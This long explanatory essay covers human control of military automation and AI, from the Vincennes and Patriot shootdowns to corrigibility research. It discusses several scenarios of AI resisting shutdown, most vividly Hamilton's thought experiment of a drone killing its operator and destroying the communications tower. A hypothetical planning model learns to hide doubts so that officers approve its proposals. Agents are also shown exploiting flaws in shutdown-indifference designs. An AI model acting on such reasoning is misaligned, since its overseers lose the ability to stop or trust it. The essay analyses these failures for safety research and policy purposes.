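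Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles. He held fire at that distance and kept sending warnings, which went unanswered. In the last half-minute before he decided, a crewman reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Aegis correctly showed it climbing the whole time. The captain's adviser on air defence could have checked this on the console in front of him but didn't, because he trusted the men making the reports. Medical officers who assisted the inquiry suggested that the crewman had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

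Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, since a climbing aircraft could still have attacked. The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

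The crew therefore needed to see Aegis's correct information more easily. Telling them to be more sceptical of the system would have done little good. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, and Fogarty recommended reconsidering their design. Rogers could have stopped the attack by not turning the key, but nothing he was hearing gave him a reason to.

### The Patriot batteries, 2003

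The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, gave the computer a larger role. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator intervenes (Hawley, 2017). In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot had to work in much busier skies, where it was easier to mistake one object for another.

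During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

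The Tornado's identification signal had also failed, the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which here means it was working without its usual link to headquarters, so nobody there could easily correct its crew.

Commanders responded by improvising an off switch. According to Hawley, they kept Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

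There was no enemy missile to hit, and Hawley thinks the interceptor's own seeker searched for one and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The Register (2004) reported that the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. Patriot crews can abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to do so. Hawley considers this unfair because the officer may not have known that his order would start an attack, and the board judged him with hindsight.

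The two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in the campaign, according to the US Army Research Laboratory. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that conditions were unusual, with coalition aircraft flying about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. With some 60 Patriot units operating, there were probably millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a tiny error rate could kill people.

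The Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. On Patriot, this bias came partly from Army policy. Hawley reports that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army cut training and the experience level of its crews because it believed the automation worked. He had warned against this in a 1992 paper. After the shootdowns, a general asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very bad at this and that it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably.

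An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended operating Patriot manually. The Air Force went further and barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This stopped the accidents. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission, but no more came after the ban.

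### The South African gun, 2007

On 12 October 2007, soldiers at the Lohatlha training ground in South Africa were firing an Oerlikon GDF-005, an anti-aircraft gun with two 35-millimetre barrels. The gun swung round and fired along the line of soldiers beside it, killing nine and injuring fourteen. Together the barrels can fire about 18 shells a second, so anyone who saw the gun turning had almost no time to act.

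Early news reports blamed the computer and described an officer who tried to shut the gun down and could not. Later accounts, including the military historian Paul Scharre's in *Army of None* (2018), point to a mechanical failure. There is no good evidence that the gun selected the soldiers as targets. Of these cases, it is the weakest lesson about software and the clearest about physical controls, because a switch on the gun is of little use to someone who must run into its line of fire to reach it.

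### Why some people succeeded

The officers who handled the false missile warnings faced a far more frightening threat than the Patriot crews did, but they made better decisions. They had a little more time and could check the computer against other sensors. Most importantly, their computers could only raise an alarm, so no weapon would fire if the officers did nothing. A Patriot in automatic mode could fire without any action from its crew.

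Weapons sometimes need to fire without waiting for a person, because a slow human decision can cost lives. Hawley accepts that crews need a high degree of automation against a large missile attack, which could overwhelm anyone trying to approve each shot. But the more an armed force relies on speed, the less it can count on someone stepping in at the last moment, so it has to set limits beforehand on where the weapon operates and what it may attack.

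Requiring a human presence does not by itself solve this. Patriot had operated for years under a requirement for "positive human control", but Hawley says nobody had clearly defined the term, and in practice it could mean little more than having someone sit at the controls. On 21 November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomy in weapons. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the directive aimed to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks.

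## 2012 to 2026: Could a military AI turn on its operators, and could they halt it?

About a decade after the Pentagon issued its directive, a US Air Force officer described an event that had never happened, in which a drone killed its operator so that it could finish its mission. News outlets around the world repeated the story, which was much closer to the popular fear than any of these accidents.

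### Colonel Hamilton's drone

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's head of AI test and operations, told the story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. According to the society's summary of his talk, a simulated drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator had the final say over each strike. Each refusal kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. After the trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the refusals.

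Hamilton soon said that he had misspoken and that the "simulation" was a thought experiment, according to OODA Loop's *Air Force colonel backtracks over his warning*. He added that the Air Force had never run such a test and did not need one to see that the outcome was plausible.

Whether it is plausible depends on the rules the drone works under. Suppose it finds ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator will refuse three of the strikes. The drone can obey, or it can begin the mission by killing the operator or destroying the tower:

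| Rule | Obey | Kill the operator | Destroy the tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| It may fire unless the operator refuses | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, with 50 points off for killing the operator | 70 | 50 | 100 |
| It may fire only if the operator approves | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Hamilton's story follows the first two rows and correctly illustrates the problem with badly specified goals. The penalty protects the operator, but the drone still has the same reason to stop the operator's refusals, so it finds another way to stop them. Russell made the same objection to LeCun's safeguards.

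As the third row shows, the story works only if the drone may treat silence as permission, an assumption the story leaves out. Yet in OODA Loop's account, a human was supposed to approve any strike. A drone that really needed approval would gain nothing from killing the person who gives it. It might gain from forging the approval, but that is a narrower problem that engineers know how to work on. Requiring approval differs from treating silence as permission in the same way that Patriot's semi-automatic mode differs from its automatic mode.

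The story also leaves out how the drone would learn to attack its operator. A system trained by reinforcement learning learns which actions are rewarded by trying them, usually thousands of times in a simulator. It could learn to kill the operator only if programmers had made the operator a possible target in the simulation and had made the refusals stop when the operator was hit. Anyone who built such a simulator would see the result before the drone flew. A large language model would not need the practice, because its training text already describes drone operators and the radio masts that carry their orders. So the fear applies very differently to the software inside a typical drone and to a general-purpose model at headquarters.

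### A single armed drone

Many armed drones are loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target and then dive into it. Some can already do this without an operator. Russia deployed one called the V2U in February 2025, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that it can apparently find, choose and attack a target on its own. Israel's Harpy drone could already hunt enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s.

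A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

An autonomous weapon can use force without human approval, which is one condition for the popular scenario. To turn on its operators, it would also have to know that it had operators, that they could stop it, and where they or their equipment were. Its training would have to have given it a goal that they were obstructing, and it would need enough time and ammunition to act against them.

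The software in such drones shows little sign of meeting the first two of these conditions. It recognises objects, tracks them and plans routes. A drone that finds a new path to its target after losing its signal passes William James's test for having an end, at least in a small way, but that end is to reach the target. Nothing in a program that distinguishes tanks from trucks represents the drone's own commander or the possibility of being recalled.

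Time is the firmest limit on a drone turning against its operators. The American Switchblade 600 can fly for roughly 40 minutes, so if one somehow formed a plan of its own, the plan would have to succeed within the hour. The drone carries a single warhead and destroys itself when it detonates it. It can't refuel or rearm without people, and it can't copy itself into another drone.

This reassurance doesn't extend to every machine. Uncrewed vessels can stay at sea far longer than a small drone can stay in the air, and Just Security mentions an American project, Whiplash, to build autonomous armed jet skis. A drone that flies for only forty minutes can still attack the wrong convoy. But if a drone does fire on its own side, the likely explanations are a sensor error, missing information or an enemy who has taken control of it.

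### When the radio link fails

The simplest way to halt a drone in flight is to send it an abort command by radio. The Pentagon calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if its operators can end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. An abort command works only if the operators notice the problem in time, the command reaches the weapon, and the weapon is able to act on it. Once a munition is in its final dive, the operators may have only seconds to stop it.

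Because radio links fail often, designers also program lost-link behaviour, which is what the machine does when it loses contact with its operator. A hobby drone usually flies back to where it took off. A large military drone may fly a planned route and circle while its crew try to reconnect. Other options are to land, self-destruct or carry on with the mission. All of them have drawbacks in a war. A drone that flies home can lead the enemy to its crew, and one that circles is easy to shoot down.

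Enemies deliberately break these links by jamming, which means transmitting noise on the frequencies a drone uses so that it can no longer pick out its operator's signal. If a weapon stops when it loses the link, anyone with a strong enough jammer can stop it. Armed forces therefore add autonomy so that weapons can keep operating when the link fails. In June 2025 Ukraine sent small drones against airfields deep inside Russia, in an operation it called Spiderweb. Operators chose the targets, but Just Security reports that the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the ability to operate where communications are poor or blocked as the main military attraction of autonomous weapons.

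This creates a conflict that better radios can reduce but not remove. A drone that receives no signal cannot detect whether the enemy is jamming it or its operators are urgently trying to recall it. If it is programmed to stop when it loses contact, the enemy can disable it by jamming, so real armed forces have a good military reason to program it to continue. Hamilton's imaginary drone followed that rule, but it means the operators cannot switch the drone off while the enemy is jamming it.

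The abort channel is also a target, because an enemy who could send a convincing abort command could ground a whole fleet. Designers can defend against this by requiring each command to carry a code that only the operator's equipment can produce, and a serial number so that a recorded command can't be reused. This prevents forgery unless the enemy steals the keys used to produce the codes, but it does not stop jamming.

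An enemy may also be able to exploit what a drone does when it loses its control link. In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone almost intact. An Iranian engineer told reporters that his side had jammed the drone's control link and then fed it false satellite-navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran as though it were at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction, and outsiders have never established which account is correct. The method is sound in principle, since false navigation signals can divert a drone that is programmed to fly home when it loses contact.

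Limits built into the weapon work without a radio link. A timer can end the mission, and a map boundary can stop the drone from attacking outside a chosen area. These limits contain the damage but do not stop the weapon immediately. A drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour with 20 minutes left on its timer can still travel 40 kilometres. A boundary can also fail if false navigation signals make the drone miscalculate its position.

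If all this fails, the operators can use the guns, nets, interceptors and jammers that armies already have for bringing down hostile drones. These work regardless of who launched the drone or what its goal is. Jamming is the least dependable option here because the drones most likely to need stopping are those built to keep operating when jammed.

A drone's independence often depends on its settings and orders. Anduril, an American weapons company, makes the Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission under light supervision. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to approve each attack. An armed force facing heavy jamming could drop that requirement, and might not need a new drone to do so.

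### A model inside the command network

A general-purpose model that helps plan operations has none of the drone's physical limits. It runs on servers that people keep powered, and it can exist in many copies. Its advice can affect what hundreds of weapons do, though it cannot fire them itself.

Armed forces already use such models in combat. According to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), citing the Washington Post, US forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 strike targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many officers can check targets in parallel, so each may have had much longer per target, but at that rate approval could easily become a formality. The Patriot crews had far fewer decisions to approve or stop and still made fatal mistakes.

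The next step is for models to act as agents. Scale AI, a company that sells AI services to the military, promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents gather information, test plans and propose actions to commanders.

A flawed reward could give such a system a bad goal. Suppose a contractor refines a planning model by rewarding it whenever officers accept its proposals. The model might learn to leave out doubts about a target, or to describe weak evidence confidently because officers tend to approve confident proposals. Its high approval rate would make it look helpful rather than rebellious, and its operators might give it more to do. This example is hypothetical, but it has the same structure as the experiment in which feedback made a system more convincing without making it more accurate.

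To resist being switched off, the model would also need a goal that extended beyond its current task. It would have to infer that being removed would make it fail at that goal, and it would need a way to prevent the removal. That might be access to other computers or the ability to mislead the people deciding whether to keep it.

| Condition | Typical armed drone in 2026 | General-purpose model in a command network in 2026 |
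|---|---|---|
| It can work out that people might stop it, and how | No sign of this | Yes, it can reason about this from text |
| Training has given it a lasting goal its operators did not intend | No sign of this | Possible, but no public evidence of it in a military model |
| It can use force without a person's approval | Yes, in some designs | Not directly, because people or other systems act on its output |
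| It can keep working for a long time | Usually minutes or hours | Yes, while its servers run |
| It can spread or influence many weapons | Only if linked to others | Its influence is already wide, and copying itself would require access it should not have |

The drone meets only the condition about force, while the model roughly meets only those about understanding. The worrying case combines the two, with an armed force connecting a capable model directly to weapons that no longer require approval. Just Security expects something similar, with individual weapons becoming parts of a larger network, so that most of the autonomy may lie outside any single weapon.

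Halting the model looks technically easy by comparison, since it runs on known machines and an administrator can revoke its access in minutes. But people first have to realise that something is wrong, and skewed advice is much harder to spot than a drone flying the wrong way. Switching off the model also doesn't recall the target list it produced an hour earlier, which crews and weapons may already be acting on. And a headquarters that has come to rely on the model during a war may decide that it needs it too much to switch it off.

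### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in early 2026 tested the last of these difficulties, although the AI model involved had not resisted anyone. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the exclusions and argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without people.

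On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued in March. The war with Iran began on 28 February, so the nearly 1,000 targets of the first 24 hours came from a model that the government had decided only the day before to remove. The government allowed itself months to remove the model even though it had the authority to do so and no one was resisting.

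The dispute raised the question of who controls a military AI system, the company that made it or the state that uses it. A company can forbid certain uses by contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, or cut off access if the model runs on servers the company controls. In court, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during military operations. Anthropic replied that it could not do so once Claude was running on the government's own systems. If that is right, in practice it could restrict military use only through the contract, the model's training and its choice of whether to supply the next version.

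The state's position has a lot in its favour. A commander can't rely on a weapon that a private company might turn off during a battle, and voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. A company-controlled remote switch would also give an enemy another target.

The argument for the company as a second party is that it may know more about how its model fails, and that it can object when the first party is too committed to stop. This has some force when the danger is that users have come to trust the model too much. It has less force if the company can't see what the model is doing, which is normal on a classified network. A better second party might be a government official who has full access and no part in running the operation.

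The dispute was partly about who counts as the operator. A model that refuses a general's request because its developer trained it to could be disobeying its operator or obeying it, depending on who the operator is under the contract. People who worry about AI systems ignoring orders therefore need to specify whose orders they mean.

### What American rules require

The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not ban autonomous weapons, although news reports often claim that it does. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets conditions on these weapons, including that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government treats "appropriate" as a flexible term, and human judgment can mean deciding where and when to use a weapon without controlling it after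 launch.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires that trained operators have clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commanders intended, and if it can't, it must break off or request further instructions. Designers must guard against tampering. For most new autonomous weapons, three senior officials must approve the project before formal development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this requirement in urgent cases.

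The directive doesn't require a live radio link to every weapon, so it doesn't guarantee that someone can always switch one off. Operator-supervised weapons must have a way for people to intervene, but the wider category of autonomous weapons includes some that nobody can call back. The directive also accepts some risk, which is reasonable for a weapon. It lists jamming and false signals as causes of failure, and its standard for designers is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

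In February 2020 the defence secretary adopted five ethical principles for AI, the last of which comes closer to such a promise. It requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This one-sentence principle covers the military's AI generally, including a planning model. The directive's detailed tests and reviews don't apply to a planning model, because the directive excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. The drone therefore gets the full review, even though the planning model meets more of the conditions for acting on its own goals.

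In June 2026 President Trump told the armed forces to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09. Tan (2026) wrote in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Chinese-language report for the news agency Xinhua, that the government had not published a new version by late September. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so lawmakers could learn of a revision before the public does.

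Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising around these weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials had received near-term deadlines for setting it up.

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would require human operators to keep a means of disengaging or deactivating any deployed system that showed unintended or illegal behaviour. Because the requirement would be law, a defence secretary could not remove it by rewriting a directive. The bill applies to "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, which would help close the gap for planning models. Approvals would expire after three years, so the Pentagon would have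 to review systems it had already cleared.

The exceptions are broad, however. They include supervised weapons that defend against sudden or massed attacks, which is the job Patriot was doing in 2003. Another exception covers "systems that are not weapon systems", and a lawyer could use it to exclude planning models after all. The defence secretary could also exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors, after finding it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives, unless a defence committee in Congress objected within 30 days. That last exception makes some sense, because human supervision doesn't always make a weapon safer. But it would let the Pentagon do without the off switch on weapons that nobody continuously monitors.

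### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

By the end of 2025 their expert group, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), had a draft that addressed the off switch directly. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) asked states to ensure that people could deactivate these weapons "in a timely manner", or that the weapons could destroy or disable themselves, or both. Because either option was enough, a weapon that shuts itself down after a set time would satisfy the clause even if jamming kept orders from reaching it. Another clause would have kept a weapon from significantly changing its own mission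 without human intervention, which was the closest the draft came to addressing the fear of a machine choosing its own goals.

Both ideas were still in the draft when the last week of talks began. On 1 September 2026, Human Rights Watch's statement to the meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), urged governments to keep them. On the final day, American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours cutting the text in private. NV lists several of the deletions, including requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably and that people verify AI-chosen targets before a strike. The deactivation clause isn't on that list, but the list is incomplete, so the clause may have been cut too.

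The group adopted what remained by consensus on 4 September. At a meeting the following week, the group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, called the agreement "a monumental result" and said it still required human judgement and control, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Austria's delegate welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

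States agree less about "control" than they appear to. Russia told the same meeting that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. Turkey said, in another United Nations transcript, that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control of a weapon. Turkey's reading is reasonable up to a point, since constant control is impossible when communications are jammed. But if each state defines control for itself, a weapon that nobody can recall may count as controlled because someone chose to launch it.

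In November the member states met again to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened during the last night. Løvold writes for an organisation that wants a treaty, but the account of the drafts is specific. At about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

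The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward. The arrangement keeps the United States, Russia and China in the same talks, which a treaty written only by willing countries might not do. For the next two years, though, the country that builds an autonomous weapon will largely determine whether it has an off switch.

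### Nuclear weapons

The major powers have come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision. The Coons bill would go further in one respect by making it illegal for the Pentagon to use AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

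The Lima statement is short and sets up no inspections, and Russia has resisted similar language in international forums. Kimball (2026) notes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to modernise their nuclear forces. The statement still has some value because it rules out a fully automatic version of the Soviet Perimeter system. Neither Washington nor Beijing gives up much by keeping to it, since leaders have their own reasons for not letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

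The statement covers the decision to use the weapons but not the information behind it, which the American policy at least mentions. A modern system might combine satellite and radar data itself and give an officer a single high-confidence assessment. The officer would still control the decision, but would no longer have the separate sources that Petrov used to check the machine in 1983.

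## 2015 to 2026: Designing a machine that accepts being switched off

Petrov could overrule his computers because they had no reason to stop him. A more capable system might have one, since it can't finish its task once someone switches it off. Operators can guard the switch, and researchers have also tried to design systems with no reason to tamper with it.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave this aim its name. A corrigible system lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, preferably helps them do so, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the system repairs it or at least reports the fault. It builds other systems only if people can shut those down too.

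The simplest approach is to penalise tampering, like the 50 points taken from the coffee robot. Soares and colleagues thought this was a mistake, because the robot would still have a reason to search for loopholes. They compared it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They wanted a design in which the robot never starts looking for loopholes.

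In 2015, Soares and colleagues simplified the problem to one agent and one button. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button. It must not prevent a press, and it must not cause one either, because an agent whose goals favored shutdown might do something alarming to get someone to press the button. Any new system it builds must also shut down when someone presses the button. Otherwise, the agent should do its job as well as it can. They knew of no design at the time that met all five requirements.

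### Utility indifference: compensating the agent for a shutdown

The oldest of the main proposals is Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. This doesn't make the AI safe, because it can try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the detonation happens.

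Take the agent from the earlier worked example, which gets 10 points for finishing its task and faces a 10% chance of shutdown. Suppose it can spend half a point to prevent a press, or half a point to make sure one happens. Its best choice depends on what it gets for being shut down:

| Credit for a shutdown | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.0 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
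| A fixed 15 points | 10.5 | 9.5 | 14.5 |
| Whatever it would otherwise have expected | 10.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The agent blocks the button if it gets no credit for being switched off, and tries to get itself switched off if the credit is too large. A fixed credit of 10 would also work here, but only while the task is worth 10 points. If the agent came to expect more than that, for example by winning a lottery, it would again have a reason to avoid shutdown. The credit therefore has to change with the agent's expectations.

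Soares and colleagues wrote this as a formula. Let N be the agent's score on its ordinary task and S its score for shutting down properly. The agent receives:

- N, if nobody presses the button
- S + (expected N without a press − expected S with a press), if somebody does

The part in brackets compensates the agent for the task it lost and cancels any gain or loss it expected from the shutdown itself. Nothing the agent does after the press changes that part, so its best option is then to shut down properly. Before the press, it acts exactly as if it believed nobody would ever press the button. Soares and colleagues proved that it will not accept even the smallest loss just to change the chance of a press.

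The same proof shows that the agent won't give up any points to keep the button working. Suppose the agent is managing a building site and writing the software for its cranes. Making the cranes obey the shutdown button would lower the agent's score by 0.1 points. If it left this out, the cranes would keep moving after a shutdown, which the designers score as −1,000.

If the agent connects the cranes to the button, it expects 9.9 points whether or not the button is pressed. If it doesn't, it expects 10 points either way, because a press brings −1,000 plus a correction of 10 − (−1,000). The correction cancels the penalty, so the agent leaves the cranes unconnected and saves 0.1 points. It isn't trying to prevent the shutdown, but it gives the shutdown no weight. *Human Control* (2023) proves that indifference can still work under certain assumptions, but one of these is that people keep the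 ability to shut down any subagents, which is much of what the design was supposed to secure.

Soares and colleagues also found a stranger failure, in which the agent arranges its own shutdown. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score "without a press" is 10, and the formula credits the agent with 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. An agent that could not reach its button might commit to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button.

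A different way of calculating the expected score might fix the coin problem. Soares and colleagues considered the crane problem harder to fix, because the balancing that makes the method work also causes the failure. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version of this balancing, which sets the credit only once the agent reaches a situation where someone can press the button. Such an agent may still avoid those situations, or turn itself into an agent without a button.

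All of this assumes that the designers can define a proper shutdown. For a program on one computer, it may mean saving its state and cutting the power. An agent in charge of heavy machinery might endanger people by letting go of the controls at once. An agent that had to dismantle everything it had started might need to keep running for days.

### Safe interruptibility: learning that ignores the button

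An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions through trial and error, without understanding what an off button does. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside, a more important job, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it rains the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If a rainy trip earns nothing, the average trip is worth only 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the operator only wanted to keep it dry. A robot that could disable its off button might learn to do that instead.

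Orseau and Armstrong's solution has two parts. The first is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour and not as something the world does to it. The second is to choose a learning algorithm that doesn't hold the interruption against the action that came before it. They compared two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a running estimate of what each action is worth, and after each step they move the estimate towards a target:

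- Q-learning: reward now + γ × value of the *best* next action
- Sarsa: reward now + γ × value of the next action *actually taken*

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is close to 1 and the robot has just gone outside into the rain. The best next action is to carry a box, worth 1, but the operator forces a shutdown, worth 0. Q-learning uses the 1 and Sarsa uses the 0. After many trips, a robot trained with Q-learning values going outside at about 1 and keeps going out, while one trained with Sarsa values it at about 0.5 and stays in to sort boxes.

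Q-learning is therefore already safely interruptible. Sarsa can be made safely interruptible with a small change, so that it updates its estimates using the action it would have chosen if nobody had interfered. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses the harder case of several agents learning at once.

The guarantee holds only if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if the operator always stops it in the same place. The button must therefore sometimes fail during training, with the chance that a press takes effect starting below 100% and rising towards it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is enough to set this chance at 1 − c/log *t* after *t* steps, where c is a constant no greater than 1. With c at 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps, which might be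 acceptable in a simulator but not on a firing range.

Orseau and Armstrong also proved a version of the result for an idealised agent that learns to act almost optimally in any world that follows fixed, computable rules. They offered it as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown, and it is a fair one. But the agent accepts shutdown by acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so, like the indifferent agent, it makes no preparations. Orseau and Armstrong left open how to design an agent that knows it will be stopped at 2 a.m. every night and prepares for it.

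They were also unsure whether the approach extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating what each action is worth. Developers refine language models mostly with methods of this kind, and the models can also learn about off switches from their training text.

### The off-switch game: a machine that is unsure what people want

The first two designs are meant to make the machine disregard the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead proposes giving it an incentive to keep the switch working. Stuart Russell, who later argued with LeCun about the coffee robot, was a co-author.

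In their game, a robot is considering an action. Its only aim is to do what is good for a particular human, but it isn't sure how good the action would be. This unknown value is called U. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer, which means proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the off switch.

If the robot decides alone, the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0), where U is the action's value to the human and E is the average over the possibilities the robot considers. If it defers to a human who knows U and chooses rationally, it can expect E[max(U, 0)], because the human will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Deferring is never worse than deciding alone, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. It helps only if a press of the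 switch carries information about U. If lightning were equally likely to hit the switch whatever the value of U, the robot would gain nothing by leaving the switch exposed.

Suppose a planning system is considering whether to send a supply convoy down a shorter road. It estimates a 60% chance that sending the convoy is worth +10 to its commander and a 40% chance that the road is mined, which would make sending it worth −20. The expected value of sending the convoy without asking is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Switching itself off is worth 0. Deferring to a commander who knows whether the road is mined, and would stop the convoy if it were, is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the system asks.

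Real commanders make mistakes. If the commander chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether or not the road is safe, deferring is worth 6 − 14*e*. Deferring is still the best option until *e* reaches about 0.43, above which the system would do better to switch itself off. If the system is instead 95% sure that the road is safe, acting alone is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so deferring is best only while *e* is below about 0.095.

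| System's confidence that the road is safe | Act alone | Defer to a perfect commander | Defer to one who is wrong 10% of the time | Error rate at which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 | About 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 | About 9.5% |
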